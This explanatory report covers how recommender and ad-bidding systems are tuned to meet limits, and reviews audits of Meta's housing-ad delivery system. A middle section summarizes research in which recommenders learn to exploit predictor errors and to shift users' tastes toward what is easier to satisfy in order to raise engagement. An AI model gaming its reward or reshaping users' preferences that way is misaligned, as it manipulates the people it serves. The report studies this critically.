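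Suppose the tolerated loss in listening time is 0.5%. A test passes if it estimates a loss of 0.1%, with a plausible range from a 0.4% loss to a 0.2% gain. A test with the same estimate but a range from a 0.7% loss to a 0.5% gain fails, because a loss of more than 0.5% is still plausible. This rule is stricter than launching any change that shows no statistically significant harm, because a small, noisy test can easily fail to detect harm.

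Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good change to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% would require a pass rate of about 98% on each guardrail, which takes more users or a longer experiment. Spotify's method corrects for this at the planning stage.

People choose the guardrails, the tolerated losses and the acceptable risk of error, and the statistics are then computed automatically. Small tolerated losses can add up. Twenty launches that each reduce a metric by 0.3% would reduce it by about 6% in total, even though each passed a 0.5% guardrail. Preventing this requires a limit on the cumulative loss, or a group of users who stay on the old version for comparison.

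### Letting a policy choose the weights

Pinterest has gone further and let a learned policy choose the weights for each ad request. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System at Pinterest* (2025), by Yang, Ben Ayed and colleagues, starts from a formula that adds up weighted predictions of what users will do. Engineers used to tune the weights by hand, so very different users got the same weights, and the weights didn't change with the seasons. The new policy is trained to choose the weights that maximize reward, given the details of each request. It learns directly from logs of past requests, without a value function, because the rewards are too noisy and uneven to estimate well.

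In a live A/B test against manual tuning, the policy raised the click rate by 9.7% and the rate of long clicks, where people stay on the advertiser's page for a while, by 7.7%. These gains are large for a mature ad system, but they cover only the part of traffic where the policy ran, and clicks are an imperfect proxy for whether people wanted the ads.

The policy sets the ranking weights, but engineers still define the reward. If they score a click as 1 and a long click as 3, those two numbers shape the weights for every user. Engineers therefore exercise their judgement through the reward instead of setting the weights directly. That judgement is harder to see, because no single set of weights describes how the system treats everyone.

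### Asking users what they valued

Tuning can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, writes that the company first ranked videos by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. When it started using watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but the company accepted the loss because it thought watch time better reflected what people valued.

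Watch time is also an imperfect measure, since people can regret videos they spent a long time watching. YouTube therefore asks some users to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have responded.

Suppose a user would watch one video for ten minutes, with a 30% chance of rating it highly, and another for six minutes, with an 80% chance. The second video has less watch time but more expected valued watch time (4.8 minutes versus 3).

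Google researchers have applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues jointly train a network that predicts users' survey answers and one that recommends items, and they include predicted satisfaction in the recommender's reward. They report promising results from live experiments on a large commercial platform.

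Users can report things in surveys that their clicks don't reveal, but the company still writes the question, decides how many stars count as satisfied, and sets how much weight the answers get relative to watch time. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. Because the reward relies on predicted answers, the policy can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as Kuaishou's generator did.

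### Who gets a say

Operators have practical reasons to choose values through small live tests. Agarwal and colleagues argue that recorded data alone often can't determine the weights, because the feed and its users keep changing. Kuaishou's engineers found it hard to set a sensible minimum for comments in advance. A test on a few percent of users shows the trade-offs of each setting before it reaches everyone, and a bad setting is easy to reverse. A regulator who picked a number without such tests could easily set a limit that is impossible to meet or that changes nothing.

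One objection is that the people affected have no say. Imana and colleagues point out that platforms decide what counts as relevant and infer it from imperfect behavioural signals. The test doesn't give users a say, because they produce data in it but don't choose between the outcomes. Negotiation with a regulator represents them only indirectly. The settlement left the targets to Meta and the Justice Department, with no formal role for the people who see housing ads or the advertisers who pay for them.

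Another objection is that short tests favour outcomes that can be measured quickly. Much of the gain from Kuaishou's retention policy came between days 80 and 100, long after a typical test would have ended, and harms can take just as long to appear. Platforms never observe some outcomes. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that many housing, job and credit deals happen elsewhere, so it may not know which ads helped people. Impressions can be counted within days, which helps explain why the settlement sets limits based on them rather than on outcomes such as how many people found a home.

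Live tests are just as useful for finding out what a setting does despite these objections, which concern who should choose between the results. For that choice, the Meta targets have an advantage over an internal weight, even without a published rationale, because anyone can read them, point out that a 10% threshold barely protects a small group, and argue for a different number.

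## Do the limits hold when users, prices or competitors change?

A policy has to keep meeting its limits after launch, when conditions may differ from those in training. Sometimes users' tastes change or rival advertisers raise their bids. Sometimes the logs or the simulator misrepresented live conditions from the start. The system itself can also change the users and markets it learns from. Operators can use fresh measurements to correct a policy for a change in prices, but those measurements can't show whether users changed on their own or because of what the system showed them. Finding that out requires a comparison with similar users who saw something else.

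### How long a correction takes

Suppose video B's like rate falls from 0.05 to 0.04 in the two-video feed from the first section. With the multiplier fixed at 500, the feed misses the floor of 0.03 likes per view. The multiplier would need to rise to about 667 to meet it.

A multiplier that updates daily adjusts gradually. If it is at 510 when tastes change, it rises by 30 a day, and everyone sees only A for six days. After that, the feed settles into showing A for one day for every two days of B.

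A fixed multiplier can also cause a loss when conditions improve. If B's like rate rises to 0.06 instead, a multiplier of 500 makes the policy always show B. Likes are then twice the floor, but watch time is 40 seconds per view when 52 was possible. No limit is broken, so an operator who monitors only the limits won't notice the lost watch time.

The worst case is a change that makes the limit impossible to meet. Suppose B's like rate falls to 0.025 for 100 days and then returns to 0.05. During those 100 days no mixture reaches the floor, so the multiplier keeps climbing, to about 1,890. When B recovers, the policy shows only B for the next 47 days while the multiplier comes back down. In a sense this is correct, since the extra likes make up for the earlier shortfall and restore the long-run average. But users who open the app in that period are worse off because of a shortage that is already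 over, and an operator might reasonably prefer to reset the multiplier by hand.

### Bidding in an unfamiliar market

Ad prices can change from one day to the next, and a bidder sees only part of the market. In a second-price auction, for example, the bidder learns the highest rival bid only after winning. *ROI-Constrained Bidding via Curriculum-Guided Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a bidder designed for these conditions using data from Alibaba.

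They first removed the penalty weight from the reward. Suppose one way of bidding wins a value of 100 in a day but leaves the return 0.2 below its target, while another wins 80 and meets the target. With a penalty weight of 50, the first scores 90 and is preferred. In the new reward, a day that meets every limit scores its value and a day that misses one scores minus the size of the miss, so the first way of bidding scores −0.2 and the second scores 80. No amount of extra value can make up for a miss. The researchers call this a hard barrier, although the software can still make bids that lead to a miss.

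A reward that arrives only at the end of the day gives the program little to learn from. Training therefore starts with limits and a reward for every half-hour, then loosens the half-hourly limits in stages until only the daily ones remain.

The Bayesian part of the program handles market changes by keeping a probability distribution over the kinds of market it might face that day. Every half-hour, the program draws one kind of market from that distribution, bids as if it were in that market, and updates the distribution with the results. If its typical bids win fewer auctions than usual, for instance, it should give more weight to markets with high prices.

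The test replayed 80 days of logs, averaging two million impressions a day. The researchers trained on 30 ordinary days and tested on 30 others, plus 20 days that differed because of shopping festivals, hostile activity or changes to the ad system. The figures below are medians over repeated training runs, with a minimum return of 1 and no budget limit.

| Method | Shifted days that met the return limit |
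|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5% |
| Same method without the Bayesian part | 35% |
| Alibaba's 2021 system | 15% |

On ordinary days, the full method's median was 100%. The Bayesian part evidently helped a lot, but even the best method missed its limit on more than a fifth of shifted days. The logs also contain no data on how rivals would have reacted to its bids.

On the ordinary days, a much simpler method, which uses one bid ratio calculated from the training days, met the limit nearly every time but won far less value than was possible. An advertiser who accepts the lower value can therefore use a cautious fixed ratio instead of a method that adapts. The learned-multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues matched the new method in its best runs, but its results varied widely, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the method's sensitivity to the multiplier's starting value.

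Bidding software can also adapt to such changes by recalculating often. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* predicts how changing bids would affect total cost and value for the rest of the day. At each of 48 steps, the software finds the highest bid level that fits the remaining budget and the highest that keeps the cost per conversion on target, then uses the lower of the two.

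The paper proves that this corrects some errors much better than others. If the traffic forecast is too high, the software soon adjusts based on actual spending. With steady traffic over 48 steps, the bound on overspending multiplies a constant forecast error by about 4.5 instead of 48. An error in the estimate of how cost responds to bids is not reduced in this way, because the software repeats it at every step.

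In simulation, the researchers raised rivals' budgets by 10% and tightened cost targets by 20%. Violations rose from 6.5% to 9.8% for the new method, from 8.2% to 15.3% for a standard pacing controller, and from 10.8% to 28.7% for a Decision Transformer, a model that imitates logged bidding sequences with good outcomes. These changes were moderate and applied from the start of each simulated day, so the test doesn't show what happens when prices jump partway through the day.

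### Limits that arrive after training

Advertisers also change the limits themselves. *HALO*, by Dong, Cao and colleagues (2025) at the shopping platform Shopee, reports that about a third of campaigns do so within a single day. A policy trained for one budget or target may then have to meet another without time for retraining.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) handles changing limits with a diffusion model that, like DiffBid, generates whole sequences of decisions. A "budget" in this paper is a cap on any running total, not only money. In theory, the method gives zero probability to every sequence that breaks the current limit and, among the rest, favours those with higher reward. Changing the limit changes which sequences are allowed but doesn't require retraining the model. After each step, the software subtracts what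 it has used from the budget and plans again with the remainder.

This works only if the logs contain enough sequences that meet the limit. To reduce distribution shift, the method also caps how far its plans may move from the logs, measured by KL divergence. If only 20% of logged sequences meet a limit, discarding the other 80% produces a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.6. If the cap is lower than that, no plan can satisfy both the cap and the limit.

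In theory, every sequence will meet its limit, but diffusion models need a smooth score to guide them, so the software subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of overshoot instead of forbidding it. In one simulated task, raising the penalty helped up to a point, but an extremely large one made both reward and compliance worse.

The researchers then ran the method for ten days on a live ad platform, where it set bids for 29,660 advertisers whose return targets could change daily. It broke the return limit in 14.69% of cases, compared with 18.66% to 22.94% for four other methods. Two of those four had been trained for a single average budget, although real budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000, so the fairest comparison is with the 18.66%. Advertisers' total payments were also 7.15% higher than under the method that broke the limit most often. Higher payments were the main goal of this test,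 and they benefit the platform but not necessarily the advertisers.

HALO uses failed bidding attempts as training data. Suppose a bidder has a budget of 100 and tries a fixed bid level that would spend 140. That level is too high for this budget but right for a budget of 140. HALO relabels each trial with the budget it would have suited, then fits one smooth curve from budgets to bid levels and another from budgets to expected value. When an advertiser changes her budget, HALO reads the new bid level off the first curve. If the second curve predicts that the day's return will fall short of the target, HALO lowers planned spending until the predicted return meets it.

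Dong and colleagues tested HALO on the AuctionNet benchmark, with budgets from 50% to 150% of the original. They ran no live test.

| Budget | HALO met return limit | Alibaba's 2021 system met it | HALO conversions | 2021 system conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 18.58 | 14.92 |
| 100% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 31.35 | 23.50 |
| 150% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 42.25 | 29.50 |

The conversion figures count only periods in which the bidder met its limit. HALO did better on value but not on compliance. The older system met the limit at least as often at every budget, including the two missing from the table, though the difference was at most a few of the 48 simulated advertisers.

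The same 2021 system met its limit on only 15% of the shifted days in the test by Wang and colleagues. Different implementations may explain part of the contrast, since researchers with a competing method set up the 2021 system in both tests. A change of budget in an otherwise familiar market is also a much easier test than a shopping festival, so a compliance rate means little without a description of what changed.

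### The simulator gap

Even if nothing changes after launch, a policy can miss its limits if its simulator was inaccurate. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) tested ten bidding policies both in Alibaba's simulator and on live traffic. The policy with the best simulator score came ninth on live traffic, 2.5% below the comparison policy, while the best policy on live traffic had ranked seventh in the simulator. The five policies with the highest simulator scores gained an average of 0.6% on live traffic, compared with 2.9% for the other five.

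The simulator clearly couldn't pick the best of the ten policies. It might still have ruled out much poorer ones, and ten policies with fairly similar scores can't prove that it was worse than useless. Mou and colleagues give two main reasons for the failure. The simulator leaves out the first stage of real auctions, which uses a rough estimate to narrow about a million advertisers to about a hundred. It also keeps market prices constant, whereas real rivals change their bids. Meta's housing-ad system also did considerably worse live than in simulation.

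The researchers' answer was to learn from live auctions while limiting the damage. For a few consecutive steps in the day, an exploration program tries bids slightly above or below those of the existing policy. The program may differ by at most

ξ = ε / (L × ΔT),

where ε is the loss the operator will tolerate, L is the most that a one-unit change in a bid can reduce the day's value, and ΔT is the number of exploratory steps. (This version ignores discounting.) If a day is normally worth 1,000, the tolerated loss is 5%, L is 20 and exploration lasts five steps, each bid can move by 50 / (20 × 5) = 0.5 either way. Within that range, the program favours bids that the policy in training rates highly. The engineers then retrain on the new data, using a form of the conservative Q-learning that LinkedIn used for notifications, and repeat the cycle.

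In a live test using 1,300 advertisers' own money, exploration reduced the value they won by an average of 1.83%, compared with 3.32% for plain random variation. Both averages are under 5%, but some advertisers may have lost more.

After three rounds of exploration, the new policy won 3.75% more value than the 2021 system in live tests on 1,500 advertisers. A policy trained only on live logs from the existing bidder, before any exploration, was already 3.20% ahead. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from replacing the simulator with real data rather than from trying new bids.

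"Safety" in this work means not losing too much value. The only formal limit is the budget. The team measured returns and costs per purchase, and both improved, but it set no target for either, so it could not report a violation rate.

### When a recommender changes its users

A limit can also hold because the users who made it harder to meet have left. Suppose half the users of the two-video feed like video B in 7% of views and the other half in 3%, which averages to the original 5%. If the second half leave the app, the policy can meet the floor by showing B only a third of the time, and watch time rises from 50 to 53.3 seconds per view. Neither the like rate nor the watch time per view would reveal that the app had lost half its users.

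*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. Such effects aren't always bad, since a collision warning that prevents crashes also changes the data it receives. The concern is that a program may learn to exploit these effects when nobody intended it to.

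Rewarding only immediate results, so that a program gains nothing from changing people, can fail as a safeguard. Krueger and colleagues checked it with a very small test. At each step a program can "cooperate", which loses it half a point now but adds a full point at the next step, or "defect". A program that counts only the current step should always defect, and with basic training programs did. But they often learned to cooperate under population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had cooperated was already collecting the benefits when the copies were compared, so selection favoured it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed in three of five runs even without this selection.

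The researchers saw a similar effect in a simulated news site. They assumed that people grow more interested in topics they see and that users who dislike the top story return less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the small test but did not work well on the news site.

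Companies do something comparable when they run several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best numbers. Even when training uses a short horizon, such as Kuaishou's discount factor of zero for shares and comments, the live tests used to choose a version have a longer one. Longer tests are better at revealing slow harm, but they also allow more time for a version's effects on its users to improve its numbers.

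Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes move toward what they expect the feed to offer. Some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to satisfy. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' final tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

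| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning that counts all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but users would have found its recommendations worthless by their original tastes. Counting all three scores equally prevented most of the shift in tastes. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the short-term recommender's score. A company that cares mainly about engagement would have little reason to count the scores equally.

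The method needs a model of how users' tastes would change, which the researchers trained on simulated logs. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one. It predicted a combined score of 7.17 for a reinforcement learning policy trained on it, but the policy's actual score was 3.36.

Both studies are simulations in which the researchers built in the effect and then asked which programs would exploit it. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice.

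*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides later field evidence on feedback, from a short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and their total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

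According to the researchers, the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more of that content. Changes in the mix of recommended videos support this, although some users may simply have formed a habit of staying up.

The experiment shows that a temporary change can alter a feed long after it ends. According to the researchers, the recommender discovered tastes that users already had, so the experiment doesn't confirm the more worrying claim that recommenders gain by changing what people want. The platform also didn't set a numerical limit on late-night use. If it had, the campaign meant to help enforce the limit would have made it harder to meet, yet the campaign would have passed a test that counted only how many people saw the reminders.

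### Three weeks of evidence

Luo and colleagues followed users for two months. Live tests of constrained systems are usually much shorter:

| Live test | Length | Evidence on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's two-stage video feed | 1 day, with a frozen policy | no numerical floors |
| *PRO-Bid* | 7 days | compliance rate measured |
| *HOBA* | 7 days | cost targets met by 93.2% of campaigns, weighted by spending, up from 90.0% |
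| Lin and colleagues | 10 days | return limit broken in 14.69% of cases |
| *AHBid* | 14 days | change in compliance only |
| SWAG-Bid (Wu and colleagues) | 21 days | change in compliance only |
| Kuaishou's retention policy | more than 100 days | no minimum for any user response |

The bidding tests that measured compliance lasted three weeks at most, and the test that ran for months had no floors to check. Even 21 days is short for SWAG-Bid, because only three of its seven-day windows fit without overlapping. The compliance rate for a whole test can also be high even if compliance was poor on one day.

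The platform behind HOBA monitored the system for a month after the full launch, but the paper reports no violation rate for that month. It cites the steady gains during the rollout as evidence that the system copes with distribution shift. *SEGB* (2026), which describes a bidder at the Chinese retailer JD.com, makes the same argument about an expansion from 20% to 50% of traffic. Such an expansion tests one change, since more advertisers then bid in the same way and affect each other's prices. But it gives little evidence of how the system would handle a recession or a sudden change in what people buy.

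None of these tests reports whether the limits were violated during a shock as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. The closest substitute is the 20 shifted days from Alibaba's logs. New York's tax department faced a real shock when its call center lost staff in 2010, but its published results don't separate those months from the rest of the year.

Meta's housing-ad system has a longer record of outside checks, but those checks don't cover job and credit ads, where the system did much less to even out delivery.

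## What did audits of Meta's housing-ad system find?

Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance with the housing settlement, reported five times in a row that Meta had met every coverage target. Its figures run to August 2024 and are based on counts Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system from outside by buying ads. Ads they labelled as housing went to a much more racially balanced audience but reached about 10% fewer people for the same money.

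### Coverage in the five reports

Every four months, Meta gives the reviewer one record for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The record contains the ad's impressions in each demographic group, the impressions of all ads that each group in the eligible audience received over the previous 30 days, and the variance that Meta calculated from these counts. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and works out the share of ads within each threshold:

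| Housing ads | Trait | Variance no higher than | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
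| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

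All 40 audit figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, and all 40 exceeded the target for their period. The smallest margin was in late 2023, when 81.3% of ads in the 300-impression tier had a race variance of 10% or less, against a target of 80.1%. By mid-2024, the smallest margin had grown to 3.4 points.

Meta reached the end-of-2023 targets by August 2023, one reporting period early. After that, coverage for race kept rising while coverage for sex changed little. Some of the later change may come from the 2024 revision of the counting rules, which added longer-running ads. The reports don't include a starting figure, so they can't show how much of this coverage the system produced.

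The table has no row for small ads, but their results can be roughly estimated from it. The Justice Department (2023) told the court that ads with more than 1,000 impressions were the vast majority of housing ads. If those larger ads made up 80% of the 300-impression tier in mid-2024, only about 45% of the smaller ads in that tier were within the 5% threshold for race; if they made up 90%, only about 21% were. Part of this shortfall may be measurement error, because privacy noise distorts small counts more than large ones.

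### What the reviewer could check

The exact match with Meta's figures shows that Meta applied the variance formula correctly to its own counts, but not that the counts were right. If Meta's software had recorded 200 women's impressions as men's, both calculations would have given the same wrong answer. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. Meta also proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

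Guidehouse partly avoided this problem by inventing users and housing ads, running them through Meta's software, and comparing the output with its own calculations. The test mainly showed how much the privacy noise affects the results. Without noise, 54.2% of the invented ads were within the 5% threshold. With the noise that Meta's software adds, the average over 30 runs was only 32.9%. In the most extreme case, an ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its impressions never changed.

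The noise usually makes Meta's results look worse. If an ad's audience exactly matches the eligible audience, its true variance is zero, so errors in the counts can only raise the measured variance. For an ad with a large gap, errors in the two directions roughly cancel. But noise can also raise coverage if many ads sit just above a threshold. Suppose 100 ads have a variance of 5.5% and 50 have 4.5%, and noise pushes a fifth of each group across the 5% threshold. Then 20 ads wrongly pass and only 10 wrongly fail, so coverage rises. Guidehouse checked for this pattern in its fifth report and found the opposite, with more ads just below the thresholds than just above them.

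Sampling, by contrast, may have made the reported skew somewhat smaller than the actual skew. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of users. In the invented data, 39.2% of ads were within the 5% threshold for race when the whole eligible audience was used, compared with 41.4% in Guidehouse's samples and 43.6% in Meta's. The 4.4-point difference between Meta's samples and the whole audience is slightly larger than the 4.1 points by which Meta beat the same target for larger ads in that period. Real ads may behave differently from invented ones, and Meta still complied because it and the Justice Department had agreed to use sampling.

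While following up on the review's sampling results, Meta also discovered that its software often returned fewer users than requested (normally 6,000). In data from the last five weeks of 2023, about 10% of samples contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse considered any sample of at least 385 users large enough, and more than 99.7% of samples met that threshold.

The 385-user test is lenient because a sample of that size measures a group's share only to within about 5 percentage points, 95% of the time. Sampling error alone could therefore give a perfectly balanced ad a variance of 5%. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points. The fault probably had little effect on coverage, since most samples were far larger than 385. Guidehouse estimated how much the smallest samples could have inflated coverage, extended that estimate to the whole four months, and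 found that Meta would still have met its targets. Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024.

Meta's calculation for early 2024 also left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit. When Guidehouse added them back, Meta still met the targets.

These findings suggest the review was more than a formality, but it could test Meta's figures only with Meta's data and software. Imana and colleagues also wanted independent tests because an earlier outside audit had found that Meta's tools for finding similar audiences remained biased despite a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance.

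The researchers also worry that Meta could blame privacy noise for any mismatch between its figures and an outsider's. They write that Meta hasn't shared the main noise setting even with Guidehouse, the reviewer. This seems at least partly wrong, because Guidehouse cites the January 2023 targets agreement as defining the noise settings. But the values aren't public, so outside researchers still can't tell how large a mismatch the noise could explain.

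### Running the same ad twice

An advertiser switches the system on by labelling an ad as housing. Imana and colleagues therefore ran each test ad twice, once with the label and once without, and compared the audiences. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead of real housing, because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label. They expected the hair ad to skew toward Black women and the golf ad toward white men.

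The audit tested each of the six ads for race and for gender, on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs of ads. Every ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and received at least 1,100 impressions. The 72 ads cost at most $1,440 in total, which makes this kind of audit affordable for many outside groups.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads. To get around this, the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race and location. They uploaded lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the race tests, they took Black voters only from some parts of the state and white voters only from others. Meta reports where people saw an ad, so the researchers could tell each viewer's race from their location.

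Without the housing label, variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender tests are much less informative, because variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 even without the label.

The race result is the best public evidence that the system does what Meta agreed to, because this study found a large improvement using race from voter records. Meta's own live test covered only estimated race.

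The 10% threshold for race was probably easier to meet in these tests than in the average housing campaign, though. In 2024, 83–86% of the larger housing ads in the official reports met it. If each of the 18 tests had the same chance of passing, the chance of all 18 passing would have been only 3–6%. One likely reason the tests did better is that their audiences contained just two racial groups, in equal numbers.

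Another limitation is how the researchers estimated the baseline. Meta doesn't disclose an ad's eligible ratio, so they used the average audience of their own labelled ads, which was 42% Black and 45% male. Labelled ads are bound to look close to their own average, so if the system had shifted every ad's audience to 42% Black when the correct share was 50%, this method wouldn't have detected the error.

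A separate check makes such an error unlikely. Meta can't match every name on a voter list to an account, and it matched a larger share of white voters than Black voters, and of women than men. The matched audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the estimated baseline. This check counts people instead of impressions, and Meta gives audience sizes only as ranges, but the two methods would be unlikely to agree this closely if the baseline were far off.

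The hair ad's audience was far less skewed under the housing label. Even if the correct baseline were 50% Black users, the label would have reduced the ad's variance from 10–15% to 6–7%, which leads to the same conclusion.

### What the label changes besides bids

The experiment measures the effect of the housing label, which may do more than switch on bid adjustments. Meta also restricts targeting for housing ads and has worked to remove some inputs from the models that deliver them. Either change could affect who sees an ad.

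The employment and credit labels help to separate these effects. According to its developer guidance, Meta applies its audience restrictions to employment ads as well as housing ads. It also voluntarily runs the variance system on employment and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues gave the hair ad one of these labels, its race variance was still 13–18% against their baseline. The restrictions and the voluntary version of the system together therefore account for only about a quarter of the change that the housing label produced. The rest presumably comes from stronger bid adjustments for housing.

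Meta has since replaced the credit label with a broader one for financial products and services, which US advertisers have had to use since January 14, 2025.

### Fewer people for the same budget

Across all 36 pairs, Imana and colleagues found that the housing label reduced reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, by an average of 9.82%. It raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02% on average. The higher cost largely reflects the lower reach, because every ad had the same budget. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without the label and 902 with it, the cost per person rises by 10.9%.

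A changed bid doesn't always change the price in a single auction, but in most of these pairs the labelled ad cost more per person reached over the whole campaign. If the ads spent their full budgets, Meta collected the same amount from the labelled ad for reaching fewer people.

In four of the hair ad's six tests, the label reduced reach in both of the groups the researchers compared, which they describe as levelling down. In another, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a matching gain for the other. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men's reach and cost, but their conclusions did not change.

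Both groups lost viewers in four tests, but three of those were gender tests, which provide little evidence about levelling down. If an ad reaches a tenth fewer people and the split between men and women barely changes, fewer men and fewer women must see it. The race tests are more relevant because the system had a large racial gap to close. In one of the three race tests, both groups lost viewers. In another, one group lost viewers without a matching gain for the other. Levelling down can therefore happen, but three tests of one ad are too few to establish how common it is.

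Real housing ads could also lose less reach than the test ads did. The researchers chose some of their ads because they expected a strong skew, and a skewed ad needs more correction than an ordinary apartment listing might. But the system took a few hours to start working, so a one-day campaign ran partly without it, and a month-long campaign could lose more reach.

The two copies of each ad also went to separate audiences, which kept them from bidding against each other but exposed them to different rival advertisers. A few aggressive rivals could produce a 10% difference in reach in a single pair, but they are less likely to explain an average difference over 36 pairs.

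The paper includes no response from Meta. It suggests that Meta could bear part of the cost by changing how it prices these ads. For example, if an advertiser would normally pay 8 cents for an impression and the system's higher bid raises the price to 9.5 cents, Meta could charge 8 cents and absorb the difference.

### What the targets leave open

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet all the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads, because the targets count impressions instead of people and set no minimum for the total. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the same few people were seeing the ads repeatedly, because its data don't include the number of people.

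The researchers also object that Meta could leave the largest ads uncorrected, though nobody has shown that it does. The race target at the 10% threshold could exempt 19% of ads, and the largest 19% in their sample of political ads received 78.9% of the impressions. The target at the 5% threshold could exempt 39% of ads, and the largest 39% received 90.3%.

There is no sign in the reported coverage that Meta neglects large ads. In every period and on every measure, coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the tier that also includes smaller ads. But the upper tier includes ads of very different sizes. If nine ads with 2,000 impressions each pass and one with a million fails, coverage is 90%, even though the passing ads account for less than 2% of the impressions.

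The reviewer could settle this without new data by calculating the share of impressions, as well as the share of ads, that falls within each threshold. It already has the impressions and variance for every ad. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar check that would also cover spending.

### Splitting the budget between groups

To test whether the loss of reach was avoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They made this comparison 36 times, using the same six ads. In the great majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

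A plausible reason is that the budget controls how much is spent on each group, so the software doesn't have to change bids to correct an imbalance. Within each campaign, the software can still look for the people who are cheapest to reach or most likely to click. The method is also easier to understand, because an advertiser could see exactly how much money went to each group, whereas Meta's system doesn't report its adjustments or what they cost.

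But spending the same amount on each group doesn't buy the same number of impressions if their prices differ. Suppose 1,000 impressions cost $10 for one group and $15 for another. Spending $10 on each buys 1,000 impressions for the first group and 667 for the second, a variance of 10% if the eligible audience is evenly split. To buy equal numbers with the same $20, the advertiser would have to spend $8 on the first group and $12 on the second, which buys 800 impressions for each.

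The settlement's baseline is the eligible audience, which was an estimated 42% Black in this study. An ad with half its impressions going to Black users would therefore have had a race variance of 8%, which meets the 10% threshold but not the 5% one. Meta could avoid this by splitting budgets according to the eligible audience and adjusting for prices. The paper lists variance among the measures for this comparison but gives results only for reach and cost, so it doesn't show that the cheaper method would meet the targets.

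Most housing advertisers couldn't split a budget this way themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by gender and few know the race of the people they want to reach. Meta could split the budget for them using its own estimates, and it already offers tools that divide budgets automatically. But with two sexes and the settlement's four racial groups, each ad would need eight campaigns, and a $20 budget would leave only $2.50 for each.

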